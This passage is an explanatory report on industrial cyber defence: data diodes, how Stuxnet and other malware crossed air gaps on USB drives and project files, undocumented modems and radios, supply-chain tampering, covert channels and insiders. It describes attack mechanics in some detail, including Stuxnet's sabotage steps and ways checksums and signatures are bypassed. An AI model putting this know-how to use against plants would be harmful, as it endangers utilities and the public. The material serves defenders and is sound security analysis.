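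The NCSC principles recommend transferring historian data one way, with the copy kept in a buffer network between the plant and the offices. More generally, they advise plants to make traffic outbound-only where they can. The simplest method they describe is a one-way protocol such as UDP, backed by network rules. They suggest hardware controls where the threat or risk is high, so a plant could follow much of this advice without buying a diode.

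The gateway maker Waterfall Security reads the document more favourably. Its *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* says the document heavily emphasises "push-only" designs, in which the plant sends data out and outsiders can't open a connection inward, and calls one-way hardware a powerful way to enforce this. The claim about push-only designs is close to the text, since the principles call for plants to start every connection from the inside.

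But a connection that starts inside the plant is not necessarily one-way, since TCP needs replies. The principles also allow an outside technician to reach plant equipment through an intermediate computer that checks and relays the traffic, which a strict one-way barrier would block. They support one-way copying of data but don't call for a diode at every plant's boundary.

The NCSC also points out that a diode controls only the direction of the data. When untrusted data enters through a diode, the NCSC wants hardware to check the data's structure before any software reads it, to reduce the risk from flaws in that software.

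It also advises against using two diodes in opposite directions, with software between them, for live two-way communication. China's forward and reverse devices come fairly close to this design. The main difference is that the reverse device carries files in a fixed format instead of live traffic, and Huaneng's file conversion weakens that safeguard.

The principles give one good reason to install an outward diode even where a firewall would normally be enough. A power station that learns of an attack on a connected company may need to cut its outside links quickly. With a diode, it could disconnect everything else and still send out its readings and security logs. The grid's control centre would still see how much electricity the station was producing, but would have to give instructions by telephone.

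### How many plants have one

The firmest count comes from Huaneng, which by June 2024 had upgraded nearly 1,000 isolation devices across more than 900 coal, gas, hydro, wind and solar businesses and sites, according to Ma and colleagues. About 70% were forward devices and the rest reverse. Huaneng was reporting on its own project, but it counted equipment in use. China's grid is clearly an exception to the usual description of data diodes as equipment for nuclear plants and secret government networks, even though the forward device allows a one-bit reply and so isn't strictly one-way.

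Figures for other countries are much weaker. For industries outside nuclear power and government, Story and den Besten point to vendors' literature. A vendor's customer list may show that refineries or railways use diodes, but not what share of them do.

Story and den Besten also cite a March 2024 survey report from the Control System Cyber Security Association International and the accounting firm KPMG. It found that fewer organisations used data diodes than other security technologies, and suggested that the devices' "reputation for complexity and cost" might explain this. Story and den Besten give no percentage or sample size. Andrew Ginter, one of the survey report's four authors, works for Waterfall, so the report wasn't fully independent of vendors. However, a vendor has little obvious reason to understate how many organisations use its kind of product.

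Data diodes' reputation for being expensive has some basis. Some commercial diodes have sold for more than $100,000, although one source for that figure dates from 2012. Different vendors' products also don't work with one another, so a buyer may find it hard to change supplier.

Huaneng's experience shows that the complexity comes from adapting existing software. Replacing the old forward devices alone would have cut off programs that expected longer replies, and stricter reverse devices would have blocked files that other programs relied on. The company therefore had to add software on both sides of the barrier before it could enforce the rules properly. Huaneng was legally required to do this work, but a company that is free to keep its firewall has to decide whether the extra protection is worth the trouble.

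## How did malware cross air gaps on removable media?

People carried malware across air gaps on USB drives and service laptops, usually without knowing it was there. An isolated plant still needs updates and repairs, so people have to bring files to it. Neither a data diode nor an air gap blocks files carried in by hand. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz between about 2007 and 2010. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel.

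### The centrifuges at Natanz

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the rotor wall. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so plants pipe many together into a cascade. At Natanz, each cascade had 164 centrifuges arranged in 15 stages.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes Iran's centrifuges as an obsolete design that Iran never ran reliably. Iran could build centrifuges faster than they broke, so it tolerated constant failures and added a protection system to work around them. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, three valves isolated it from the pipes while the other centrifuges kept spinning. If too many centrifuges in one stage were isolated, the gas pressure there rose and an exhaust valve opened to relieve it. Siemens controllers operated the protection system, and smaller Siemens controllers set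 the speed of the motors.

Engineers program such controllers with Siemens software called Step 7, which runs on ordinary Windows computers, often laptops. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) notes that many of these computers were not connected to the internet or even to the plant's internal network. An attacker who wanted to reach the centrifuges had to get a file onto one of these computers and rely on an engineer to connect that computer to a controller.

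### Five companies outside the plant

Every copy of Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used the logs in 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified the five networks from names in the log. Foolad Technic and Behpajooh, both in Isfahan, built industrial automation systems, as did Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed. The fifth network was named Kala, and Kaspersky thinks it most probably belonged to Kalaye Electric, which developed and tested Iran's centrifuges. Engineers at firms like these had laptops and project files that might end up at the enrichment plant, and the firms were much easier to break into than the plant.

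The rest of the world heard about Stuxnet because it spread from one of the five companies, Behpajooh. The attackers infected Behpajooh in March 2010, and a month later the malware reached Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. It then spread through thousands of computers in two or three months. By the end of September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

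Langner shows that Stuxnet can't have escaped from Natanz when an engineer's laptop caught it from an infected controller, as a popular story claims. An infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the part that spread between Windows computers. Symantec's Liam O'Murchu also concluded from the logs that all the infections began outside the plant, according to Virus Bulletin (2014).

It is less clear how the five companies were infected. Kaspersky notes that the first infection came only hours after the attackers built that version of the program, and argues that a USB drive could hardly have reached Isfahan so quickly. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on computer clocks, and Symantec warns that some may have been wrong. Symantec thinks somebody plugged the same infected USB drive into three computers at the fifth company.

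Neither Symantec nor Langner traces how Stuxnet got from a contractor into Natanz. Symantec suggests that a removable drive carried it in, but labels its whole account of the attack as speculation based on the malware's features. Langner is more confident that contractors brought it in on laptops and USB sticks. Both accounts fit the code, which could spread from a removable drive to a computer with no network connection.

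Stuxnet could also travel inside Step 7 project files, which hold a controller's program and settings. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, the earliest known version spread only this way, whether on a drive or through people sharing the files. An engineer would have had no reason to distrust the project file they had come to the plant to use.

### What it did to the centrifuges

The early version, which somebody submitted to an online virus-scanning service in 2007, attacked the protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the control room and any automatic alarms. Meanwhile it closed valves at both ends of the cascade. Gas kept flowing in but couldn't get out, and the pressure rose.

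The exhaust valves should have opened at that point. Langner believes the malware kept them closed by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that any pressure registered as normal in the valve controllers. This is much the same attack as changing the range on the boiler's pressure transmitter.

The later version, from 2009, changed the motors' speed instead. It raised the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes. The stress in the wall of a spinning cylinder rises with the square of its speed, so the faster setting increased it by

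(84,600 / 63,000)² ≈ 1.80,

or about 80%. Slowing down was also dangerous, because these rotors vibrate violently as they pass through certain speeds on the way.

Symantec and Langner disagree about how the second attack stayed hidden. Symantec says the malware recorded the earlier speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner says this version instead suspended the controller's normal program, which left the last normal speeds in the controller's memory. In either case, the operators would have seen ordinary numbers on their screens. Langner adds that they might have heard the difference if they had taken off their ear protection.

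The amount of damage is still uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakage would explain, and treat Stuxnet as a possible cause. The number is close to the 984 centrifuges in six full cascades of 164, the most that the malware could attack at once. The match is suggestive, but Langner cautions that nobody has published how many controllers were infected and that the failures could have had another cause.

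Langner argues that the attackers meant to shorten the rotors' lives and baffle Iran's engineers. They probably didn't want to destroy everything at once. Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock, so Langner doubts that wrecking all the running machines would have delayed Iran by more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet.

### Decisions made in advance

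Stuxnet could contact servers that its makers controlled, but it didn't depend on them. Symantec explains that the computer that mattered most was unlikely to have internet access, so the makers put every sabotage function into the file itself. The 2009 version worked through a series of checks on its own:

1. It looked for a particular model of Siemens controller with a particular communications card.
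2. It checked that the controller ran at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set motor speeds, from either of two manufacturers.
3. It watched the converters for about 13 days to confirm that the motors were running in the expected range.
4. It waited two more hours, changed the speeds, put them back, and began watching again.

Stuxnet's makers made these judgements beforehand and wrote them into the program, whereas an intruder with a live connection could have made them while observing the plant. When Iran blocked traffic to the makers' servers in August 2010, the copies already inside kept running. Langner points out that the makers couldn't have called off the attack, because they had no way to remove the code from infected controllers.

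Stuxnet's most important lesson for anyone who relies on an air gap is that the gap stops an attacker from controlling malware remotely, but doesn't stop malware that can carry out the attack on its own.

The air gap made the job much harder for Stuxnet's makers. They needed detailed knowledge of the plant's valves, sensors and controllers before they started, and Langner is sure they tested the malware on a working cascade with real uranium gas. A small change at the plant could also have ruined their work. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the pressure attack useless. The makers could send in corrections only slowly, because each new version had to spread from machine to machine or arrive in another project file.

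### Was there a human carrier?

Everything so far comes from studying the code and its logs. Journalists have also reported that an intelligence agent took Stuxnet into the plant.

In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported after a two-year investigation that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an engineer, Erik van Sabben, in 2005. He worked for a transport company in Dubai, and DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) adds that he did business in Iran and that his wife had family there. One of de Volkskrant's sources said he had installed a water pump carrying the malware at Natanz. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident soon afterwards, and it is unclear how much he knew.

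SecurityWeek's account of the investigation gives several reasons to doubt that a water pump carried Stuxnet. Earlier reports instead described an Iranian engineer recruited by the Dutch, and a USB drive. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, would not confirm the claim because the matter is still classified. Langner objected that a water pump can't carry a copy of Stuxnet. A pump might have come with a laptop or configuration files, but that would be a different claim.

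The early version of Stuxnet could not spread between computers by itself, so somebody had to install it or get an engineer to open an infected project file. This gives some support to the idea that a recruited agent delivered it in 2007, but a contractor could also have done so unknowingly. Langner suspects the makers added self-spreading features in 2009 because they had lost direct access to people who worked at the plant.

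The debate in the Netherlands was mostly about who had known. De Volkskrant reported that the Dutch government at the time had not been informed, and several members of parliament asked for an investigation. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argues that the Dutch services are unlikely to have acted independently. These points don't help establish whether the pump story is true.

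### Three infections with different results

Other malware has crossed into isolated networks with far less effort behind it.

In 2008 a program called Agent.btz spread through classified and unclassified American military networks. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that the infection began when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. The clean-up took about 14 months. The Pentagon banned USB drives in November 2008 and allowed limited use again in February 2010.

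In October 2012 an American power company found malware on about ten computers in a turbine control system. ICS-CERT reported that a contractor's technician had brought in software updates on a USB drive during a planned shutdown, unaware that the drive was infected. The malware was crimeware, which criminals use for ordinary theft. The plant restarted about three weeks late.

In April 2016 the operator of the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Bavaria announced it had found two common Windows infections, Conficker and Ramnit, on a computer that displayed data from the machine for moving fuel rods. It also found malware on 18 removable drives, mostly USB sticks, that staff used with office computers. The operator said the affected system had no internet connection and the malware had not affected the plant.

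The malware's purpose explains some of the difference. The people behind Conficker and Ramnit wanted to control computers and steal passwords remotely, which they couldn't do with an isolated display computer in a power station. Agent.btz was a spying tool, so it threatened the military's secrets more than its equipment, and most of the known cost came from removing it. Only Stuxnet contained instructions for a particular physical process.

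But purpose doesn't explain the turbine case. Whoever wrote that crimeware almost certainly had no interest in turbines, yet it kept a power station out of service for three weeks because of where and when it landed. The technician infected computers that the plant needed for control, just before it was due to restart, and nobody could sensibly run a turbine from them until they were clean. By contrast, the infected computer at Gundremmingen only displayed data. Common malware can therefore disrupt a plant even if an air gap makes it useless to its makers.

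### Malware built to carry secrets out

Spying on an air-gapped network is harder than sabotaging it, because spies also have to get data out. In 2021 the Slovak security company ESET reviewed 15 years of malware built for air-gapped networks. It counted only programs that set up a hidden offline channel between the isolated network and the attacker. SecurityWeek reports that ESET found 17 such frameworks (sets of programs that work together), four of which had appeared in the previous year. All 17 used USB drives and ran only on Windows.

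*Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022), a talk on the same research, divides the frameworks into connected and offline ones. In a connected framework, the attacker first takes over a computer with internet access, often in the same organisation. Malware on that computer infects any USB drive plugged into it. Staff carry the drive to the isolated side, where a second program copies files onto it. When they bring the drive back, the first program sends the files out. An offline framework has no internet-connected computer, so a person has to prepare the drive and perhaps collect it again.

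The count covers only discovered malware, and security companies mostly watch Windows computers, so it doesn't show that other systems are safe. Still, all 17 used USB drives, which suggests that attackers had little need for covert channels such as heat or sound.

A group called GoldenJackal has recently used the connected method. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* (2024) says that the group stole information from isolated government systems at least three times, again with USB drives. Nobody has established who the group works for. ESET's *GoldenJackal jumps air gap twice* says the group's tools collected information, sent it out, and passed commands and settings to other machines. The group could therefore send new commands to malware behind an air gap, although each exchange required somebody to move a drive.

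That delay would make it hard to steer an attack on a boiler, where the pressure can change in seconds. But it would not stop an attacker from copying the boiler's control program, studying it for a month and sending back an altered one.

### What the usual controls catch

NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) sets out the standard defences in two pages. Plants should buy and label their own drives, treat all others as untrusted, and let only named people use portable drives for named purposes. They should also block unneeded ports, scan drives before and after use, and check that files have not changed during transfer. The advice is sensible and mostly cheap. The table compares the main controls with the cases above.

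| Control | Where it could have helped | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning station | Gundremmingen and the 2012 turbine infection, where the malware was already common | New malware, or a harmful change to a legitimate control program |
| Dedicated drives owned by the plant | The 2012 turbine infection | Malware on the computer that supplies the files |
| Blocked or locked USB ports | Agent.btz and Gundremmingen | Anything that comes through the port staff must open for maintenance, or on a service laptop |
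| Autorun switched off | Agent.btz, which used this Windows feature to start itself | Software flaws that start a program some other way, and files that a person opens |
| Write-protected drives | The return journey in ESET's espionage cases | Anything on the way in |
| Signatures and checksums | Files altered in transit | Files altered before somebody signed or measured them |

A scanning station, a separate computer that checks every drive before it enters the plant, can work very well against ordinary malware. ICS-CERT described another American power plant where an employee asked the IT staff to look at a faulty USB drive that he used for backing up control settings. Nobody had scanned the drive before because nobody had a reason to, but an up-to-date scanner found malware on it at once. The staff then found infections on two engineering workstations.

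Stuxnet shows the limit of scanning for known malware. Langner reports that a version submitted to a scanning service in 2007 went unrecognised for about six years, and that analysts identified it only by using what they had learned from later versions. It was on no list of known malware, and it looked like a normal Siemens project.

Blocking ports is stronger, especially if staff fill them with epoxy or lock the cabinet, because software can't undo either. NIST also accepts blocking them through the computer's settings, but an intruder who takes over the computer may be able to reverse that. A plant can't block every port permanently, because technicians need at least one way to load updates. Many of them bring a laptop and connect it directly to the controller. Langner describes contractors who do this as a way around any number of firewalls and data diodes.

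Write-protection is useful mainly against spying. If drives are read-only inside the plant, malware there can't copy stolen files onto them. A plant with an outward diode can go further and send all its data out through the diode, so that no drive ever needs to leave. The protection has to be built into the drive's own hardware. Malware can ignore the sliding lock on an SD card because that lock relies on the computer to block writing. Write-protection also doesn't stop a drive from bringing in a harmful file.

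Symantec found that Stuxnet also contained code meant to infect the larger Siemens controllers whenever an engineer loaded an update. Infecting a controller during maintenance would have got past its key switch, but the code was incomplete in the version Symantec studied.

### A trusted file altered at its source

If the plant computes the same checksum for a file as the supplier did, nobody changed the file on the way. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a secret key approved the file. Neither shows that the file was harmless when the supplier sent it.

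Stuxnet used stolen keys to give its drivers (programs that run deep inside Windows) valid signatures from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. Symantec's timeline shows that the attackers signed one driver with Realtek's certificate on 25 January 2010, and that the issuer didn't cancel the certificate until 16 July. For nearly six months, a computer that checked the signature would have found it valid. An isolated computer could have gone on accepting it for longer, because someone would have had to carry notice of the cancellation across the air gap.

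The infected project files were worse, because they needed no stolen key. If a contractor's computer was infected, Stuxnet could change a file before the contractor computed its checksum. The plant would then get the same checksum, which would confirm only that the infected file had not changed in transit.

Suppose an attacker alters a new control program for the power station's turbine on the manufacturer's computers before anyone signs it. The manufacturer sends the program to the station, which puts it on a new drive that the station owns. The scanner finds nothing, the signature is valid and the checksum matches. An authorized technician turns the controller's key, loads the program and turns the key back. The controller now runs the attacker's program even though everyone has followed the rules.

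Malware may also do harm across an air gap through false data that people carry in. In April 2026 SecurityWeek reported on Fast16, sabotage malware older than Stuxnet that tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software. If an engineer used a falsified result to choose a pressure limit, someone could carry the wrong number into an isolated plant on a sheet of paper.

Testing an update on a spare controller would catch some of these changes. But Stuxnet acted only after finding the right equipment and watching it for 13 days, so a short bench test would have shown nothing. A second engineer is more likely to catch the changes by comparing the new program with the old one line by line, provided the comparison runs on a clean computer and the supplier explains each change. Most plants probably can't do this for the supplier's own firmware, because they don't have the source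 code.

If the altered program still gets through, the station depends on equipment that the update did not change. A pressure switch wired directly to the gas valve would still shut the boiler down at 115 bar. At Natanz, the protection system itself consisted of programmable controllers, and the early version of Stuxnet attacked it first.

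## What other routes around a one-way barrier stay open?

Even a data diode that works perfectly controls only its own link. Besides the USB drives and laptops that carried Stuxnet, an attacker can use unrecorded connections, equipment altered before delivery, or people who work at the plant. Researchers have also passed data between unconnected computers by heat, light, sound and radio, though mostly in the laboratory. In practice, unrecorded connections have caused the most trouble, including an incident at a nuclear plant in Ohio in 2003.

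### The contractor's line at Davis-Besse

The Slammer worm spread across the internet on 25 January 2003 by infecting servers that ran a Microsoft database program. According to an NRC information notice (2003), each infected server sent 376-byte packets to random addresses. Any vulnerable server that received one became infected and began sending packets too.

FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, had a firewall that blocked this kind of packet, but a consultant who supplied some of its software had a T1 line (a leased digital telephone line) that joined the office network behind the firewall. The worm infected a server at the consultant's company, then spread over the T1 line to FirstEnergy's office network and from there to the plant network.

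There the flood of packets stopped the computers from communicating with each other. The computers began to slow down in the morning. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the safety parameter display, a screen that shows the reactor's most important readings together, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

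This gave the operators more work but did not affect the plant's control and protection functions. *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003) reports that an analogue backup to the safety display also kept working. The reactor held no fuel and had been off since early 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over the reactor vessel.

Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, wasn't reassured. In a letter to the NRC in October 2003, he wrote that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants", and asked what the infection would have done to a running reactor. An NRC spokesman had told CBS News that operators use both systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, although neither formally counts as safety equipment. Losing them would matter most in an accident, when operators have little time to gather the same readings from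 separate instruments.

Davis-Besse had no firewall between its office and plant networks until after the Slammer infection. An outward diode between them would have stopped the worm because the consultant's line ended on the office side. If the line had ended inside the plant network, the diode would not have stopped it. An inward diode would have let Slammer through, since the worm could infect a server with one packet and needed no reply.

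In February 2002 the NRC had sent FirstEnergy and other plant owners a security order warning of outside connections that bypass network protections. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order but didn't tell the plant's computer engineers, who also hadn't heard of the patch that Microsoft had released six months before the worm. Afterwards the company began to document every external connection to its internal network, as a plant with a diode also needs to do.

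The NRC's press release (2003) pointed out that its regulations already required safety-related systems to be isolated or able only to send data. That requirement may help explain why the reactor's protection functions were unaffected. It didn't cover the two displays, and the agency told Markey that FirstEnergy had broken no rules.

### Networks that owners believed were separate

Davis-Besse was not unusual. In the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2011), Sean McGurk, who ran the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre, testified that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his teams had never found a control network that was separate from the company's business network. On average they found 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases as many as 250.

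An owner who replaced ten of those 11 connections with diodes would still have a two-way route into the plant.

McGurk's figures don't come from a random sample. Companies volunteered for the assessments, and some asked for help because they already had an intruder. He didn't say how many of the connections had a firewall or how many owners had claimed to have an air gap. His testimony also predates the one-way links that American nuclear plants agreed to install. It is good evidence that owners shouldn't assume a network is separate, but it doesn't show how many connections a typical plant has today.

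Eric Byres, an industrial security engineer, criticised air gaps in *The Air Gap: SCADA's Enduring Security Myth* (2013). He argued that modern control systems need a steady supply of outside information, such as software updates. If the owner cuts the network connection, staff bring the information in on laptops and USB drives, which are harder to supervise and just as easy to infect. Byres had a commercial interest in this argument because he worked for a company that sold industrial firewalls, but the infections on removable media support it.

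The argument is weaker against an outward diode, which still supplies data to outsiders who want it. But it doesn't let a technician adjust a pump from home. If the owner provides no approved way to do that, the technician or a contractor may install an unapproved one.

### Modems on water controllers

In the summer of 2026, hackers reached water utilities' programmable logic controllers directly over the internet. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported that utilities in at least seven states had suffered incidents since 27 July. The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked the utilities out of their equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. Minnesota alone confirmed malicious activity at more than 30 community water systems,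 according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026).

The attacks on water systems commonly targeted controllers wired directly to a cellular modem, according to a statement from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. In its July alert, CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors and system integrators had installed some of these modems, which might be missing from a utility's records and routine scans. It told even utilities with mature security programmes to check their outside connections.

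People usually have a sensible reason for installing such a modem. American University's *How hackers attack municipal water systems and why utilities are vulnerable* explains that small utilities use remote connections so that one employee can watch a distant pump, receive an alarm at night or let a vendor diagnose a fault without travelling. The contractor may then set up the same kind of connection for its other customers. The FBI and EPA saw similar third-party network setups at several victims, which could let an attacker use the same method against many targets.

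Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports that hundreds of water controllers were open to the internet in November, and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising. The share connected this way is uncertain because neither this report nor CISA's alert gives a count of undocumented modems. CISA's July figure of more than 100 systems is for systems targeted, and some of those attacks may have failed.

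Intruders also broke into two private water providers in Colorado, each serving fewer than 200 people. iTnews' *Foreign hackers targeted Colorado water systems in August* dates the break-ins to August 2026, and the governor's office made them public on 18 September. ABC News' *'Foreign actors' targeted small, private water providers in Colorado* (2026) quotes the office as saying that the intruders changed equipment settings, disabled remote access and alarms, and altered pumping cycles. The providers dealt with the intrusions quickly, and the office knew of no effect on water treatment or quality.

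According to Blyn (2026), in *Cybersecurity breach affected two small Colorado water providers, governor says*, the office blamed "foreign actors". It could not confirm which ones, but it mentioned an Iranian-backed group that had been trying to get into water systems. It didn't explain how the intruders got in. Both providers evidently had some form of remote access, because the intruders turned it off, but that doesn't show that anybody had forgotten about it.

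An earlier Colorado case shows more clearly how exposed equipment goes unnoticed. In June 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency scanned the internet and found control units at four of the state's public water systems that a stranger might have been able to operate. According to the Water Quality Control Division's *Coordination with Public Water Systems on SCADA Vulnerabilities* (2025), many utilities installed this model as early as the 1990s, and it was common for them to think hackers wouldn't care about anything so old. All four utilities removed the exposure before anyone exploited it.

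The power station with the boiler would have the same problem if the company that services the feedwater pump put a modem in the pump's control cabinet. Someone who got in through the modem could bypass the diode and send commands to the pump's controller and to anything else on the same network.

No single check would reliably find that modem. An internet scan finds only equipment that answers from a public address, so it could miss a modem on a private mobile network and would miss most leased lines. Tracing every cable by hand would find both, if the inspector opens the cabinets. A radio survey could detect the modem only while it was transmitting.

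### Equipment that arrives with a radio

Sometimes the connection is already inside the equipment when the plant buys it. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. One of the report's two unnamed sources said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months.

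Utilities often put a firewall between their inverters and the manufacturer, but a hidden cellular radio would bypass it. Reuters didn't name the manufacturers, however, and couldn't determine how many devices the experts had examined. The US Department of Energy said that undocumented functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know everything a product could do. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a smear of the country's infrastructure achievements.

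In August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration backed part of the claim. It warned that undocumented cellular radios had been found in some foreign-made inverters and battery systems of the kind that power roadside cameras and weather stations. It advised highway authorities to scan for unexpected transmissions and remove or disable any radios they found. It didn't say which country the equipment came from. Neither account showed that anyone had used a hidden radio to send a command.

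At least some of the radios may be there simply because the manufacturer uses one circuit board for several products and leaves the cellular part in place for customers who didn't order it. Whatever the reason, the buyer still has a radio that nobody is monitoring.

Known connections are a risk too. Reuters also reported that somebody in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. That month Lithuania passed a law to block remote Chinese access to larger solar, wind and battery sites.

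A hidden radio might be able to bypass the power station's diode, depending on the wiring. For example, the control room's backup battery might contain an undocumented radio. If the battery reports its charge to the control network through a data cable, an attacker might use the radio to reach the network. If the battery has only power cables, the attacker could perhaps switch it off, which would be serious during a power cut, but couldn't send a command to the boiler. Leaving out the data cable, or replacing it with a simple electrical contact that signals "low charge", is a cheap precaution that works even if nobody finds the radio.

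### Tampering before delivery

Governments have altered equipment on its way to a customer. In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria because Israel had hidden explosives in them before Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, bought them. Hezbollah had chosen this simpler technology for security because it considered mobile phones too easy to track.

Attackers have also put malware in industrial software before it reached customers. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced charges accusing Russian intelligence officers of breaking into makers of control-system software between 2012 and 2014. The officers allegedly hid malware called Havex in genuine updates, which customers then installed. The department says that this and related methods put malware on more than 17,000 devices in the United States and abroad, including controllers used by energy companies.

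Havex collected information and gave attackers a backdoor, so it was much more useful on a network with an internet connection. Behind an outward diode, it would have had to work without new instructions, as Stuxnet could. A hidden radio would restore the attacker's live contact with the plant, so finding one in a controller is worse than finding most software flaws.

An owner has few ways to be sure that a complicated device hasn't been tampered with. Taking apart one sample shows what that sample contains, but the next delivery may differ. Buying ordinary stock through a distributor, without revealing which plant will use it, makes that plant harder to target but doesn't help if the attacker has altered every unit. Using different manufacturers for the control system and the safety system limits how much one compromised supplier can do, though both manufacturers may buy chips from the same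 factory.

### Heat, light, sound and radio emissions

A covert channel is communication through a physical effect that nobody meant to carry data. Much of the research comes from Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, who have demonstrated dozens of these channels. Their experiments include AirHopper (2014), BitWhisper (2015), Fansmitter (2016), aIR-Jumper (2017) and RAMBO (2024). The table gives the best results they reported for each.

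| Experiment | Direction | Distance | Data rate | What the attacker needs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper (radio) | Out | Up to 7 m | About 100–480 bits a second | Malware on the isolated computer and on a phone nearby |
| BitWhisper (heat) | Both ways | Up to 40 cm | Up to 8 bits an hour | Malware on both computers |
| Fansmitter (sound) | Out | Up to 8 m | Up to 900 bits an hour | Malware on the isolated computer and a phone listening nearby |
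| aIR-Jumper (infrared) | Out | Tens of metres | 20 bits a second per camera | Malware inside that can control security cameras |
| aIR-Jumper (infrared) | In | Hundreds of metres or more | Over 100 bits a second per camera | Malware inside that can read the cameras' pictures |
| RAMBO (radio) | Out | Up to 7 m | Up to 1,000 bits a second, less at full distance | Malware on the isolated computer and a receiver nearby |

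In every case the isolated computer was already infected. Malware is needed to encode a message in fan noise or search camera images for commands, so an attacker who has no malware inside the plant can't use any of these channels to get in.

Most of these routes also carry data only outwards. That is a serious concern for a secret network, where an inward diode is meant to keep all data in. It matters much less at the power station, because its outward diode already sends data out continuously. Malware there could try to hide stolen files among the pressure readings, which would be far easier than using fan noise to send them to a nearby phone.

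An inbound channel is more dangerous for the station because, combined with the outward diode, it would give an attacker the two-way contact that the diode was supposed to prevent. The attacker would see the plant's readings on the business network and could send orders to the malware through the inbound channel. A 1,000-character message is about 8,000 bits, so at the rates in the table it would take 80 seconds to arrive by infrared camera and about six weeks by heat.

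Even at this slow rate, an attacker could send an eight-bit code by heat in an hour. That would be enough to start malware that already contains a complete plan.

Inbound channels depend on a sensor inside that can detect the signal and that the malware can read. Cameras are one example, and they often face the street. If the owner keeps them on a separate network with no link to the control network, a message that reaches a camera can't get to the control network. BitWhisper needs two infected computers almost side by side. The two host computers of a unidirectional gateway may well share a cabinet, but moving one to the other end of the room would put them out of range.

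These experiments show what is physically possible under favourable conditions, but all the espionage malware that ESET reviewed relied on USB drives. An attacker who can infect an isolated controller by USB would usually find it simpler to send the next command the same way, unless timing mattered. Most plants should therefore deal with modems and maintenance laptops before signals sent by heat.

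### Insiders

A person who is allowed into the plant doesn't have to cross the diode, and neither does someone who can send commands to the equipment by radio. In 2000, a former employee of the company that installed the sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a radio to send false commands to its pumping stations after the local council turned him down for a job. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

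He was no longer authorized to use the system, but he knew how it worked and had suitable equipment. A diode between the council's offices and the pumping stations would not have blocked his radio signals.

An insider may not need a computer to cause damage. In August 2014, somebody at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium opened a valve and drained about 65,000 litres of oil from the turbine of the plant's fourth reactor. The turbine ran without lubrication and was badly damaged. The reactor shut down automatically and stayed off until December. Investigators suspected sabotage by someone with access to the site, but years of inquiry didn't identify the person.

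Outsiders can also tamper with equipment if they get through the fence. *Denver man charged in public water system tampering case*, from the Colorado Attorney General's Office, describes alleged tampering at a local water system. The charges include the theft of cameras that protected the site.

Background checks, locked cabinets and a rule that two people must do sensitive work together reduce the risk from insiders. They are much less reliable than a missing fibre, since two people can collude and a trusted employee's circumstances can change. The public version of the NRC's design basis threat includes insiders, so American reactor owners have to plan for them. An insider could do particular harm by weakening the barrier for someone else, for example by connecting a modem behind the diode or fitting the return fibre the designers left out.

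### Honest staff with false information

An attacker can also bypass a diode by deceiving staff. The maker of the power station's turbine studies vibration readings from the copy on the business network and telephones the control room if a bearing seems worn. An intruder on that network can't control the turbine directly, but could alter the copy to make a healthy bearing look ready to fail. The maker would call in good faith, and the operators might shut the turbine down.

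The opposite change could be worse. If the intruder made a failing bearing look healthy, nobody would call.

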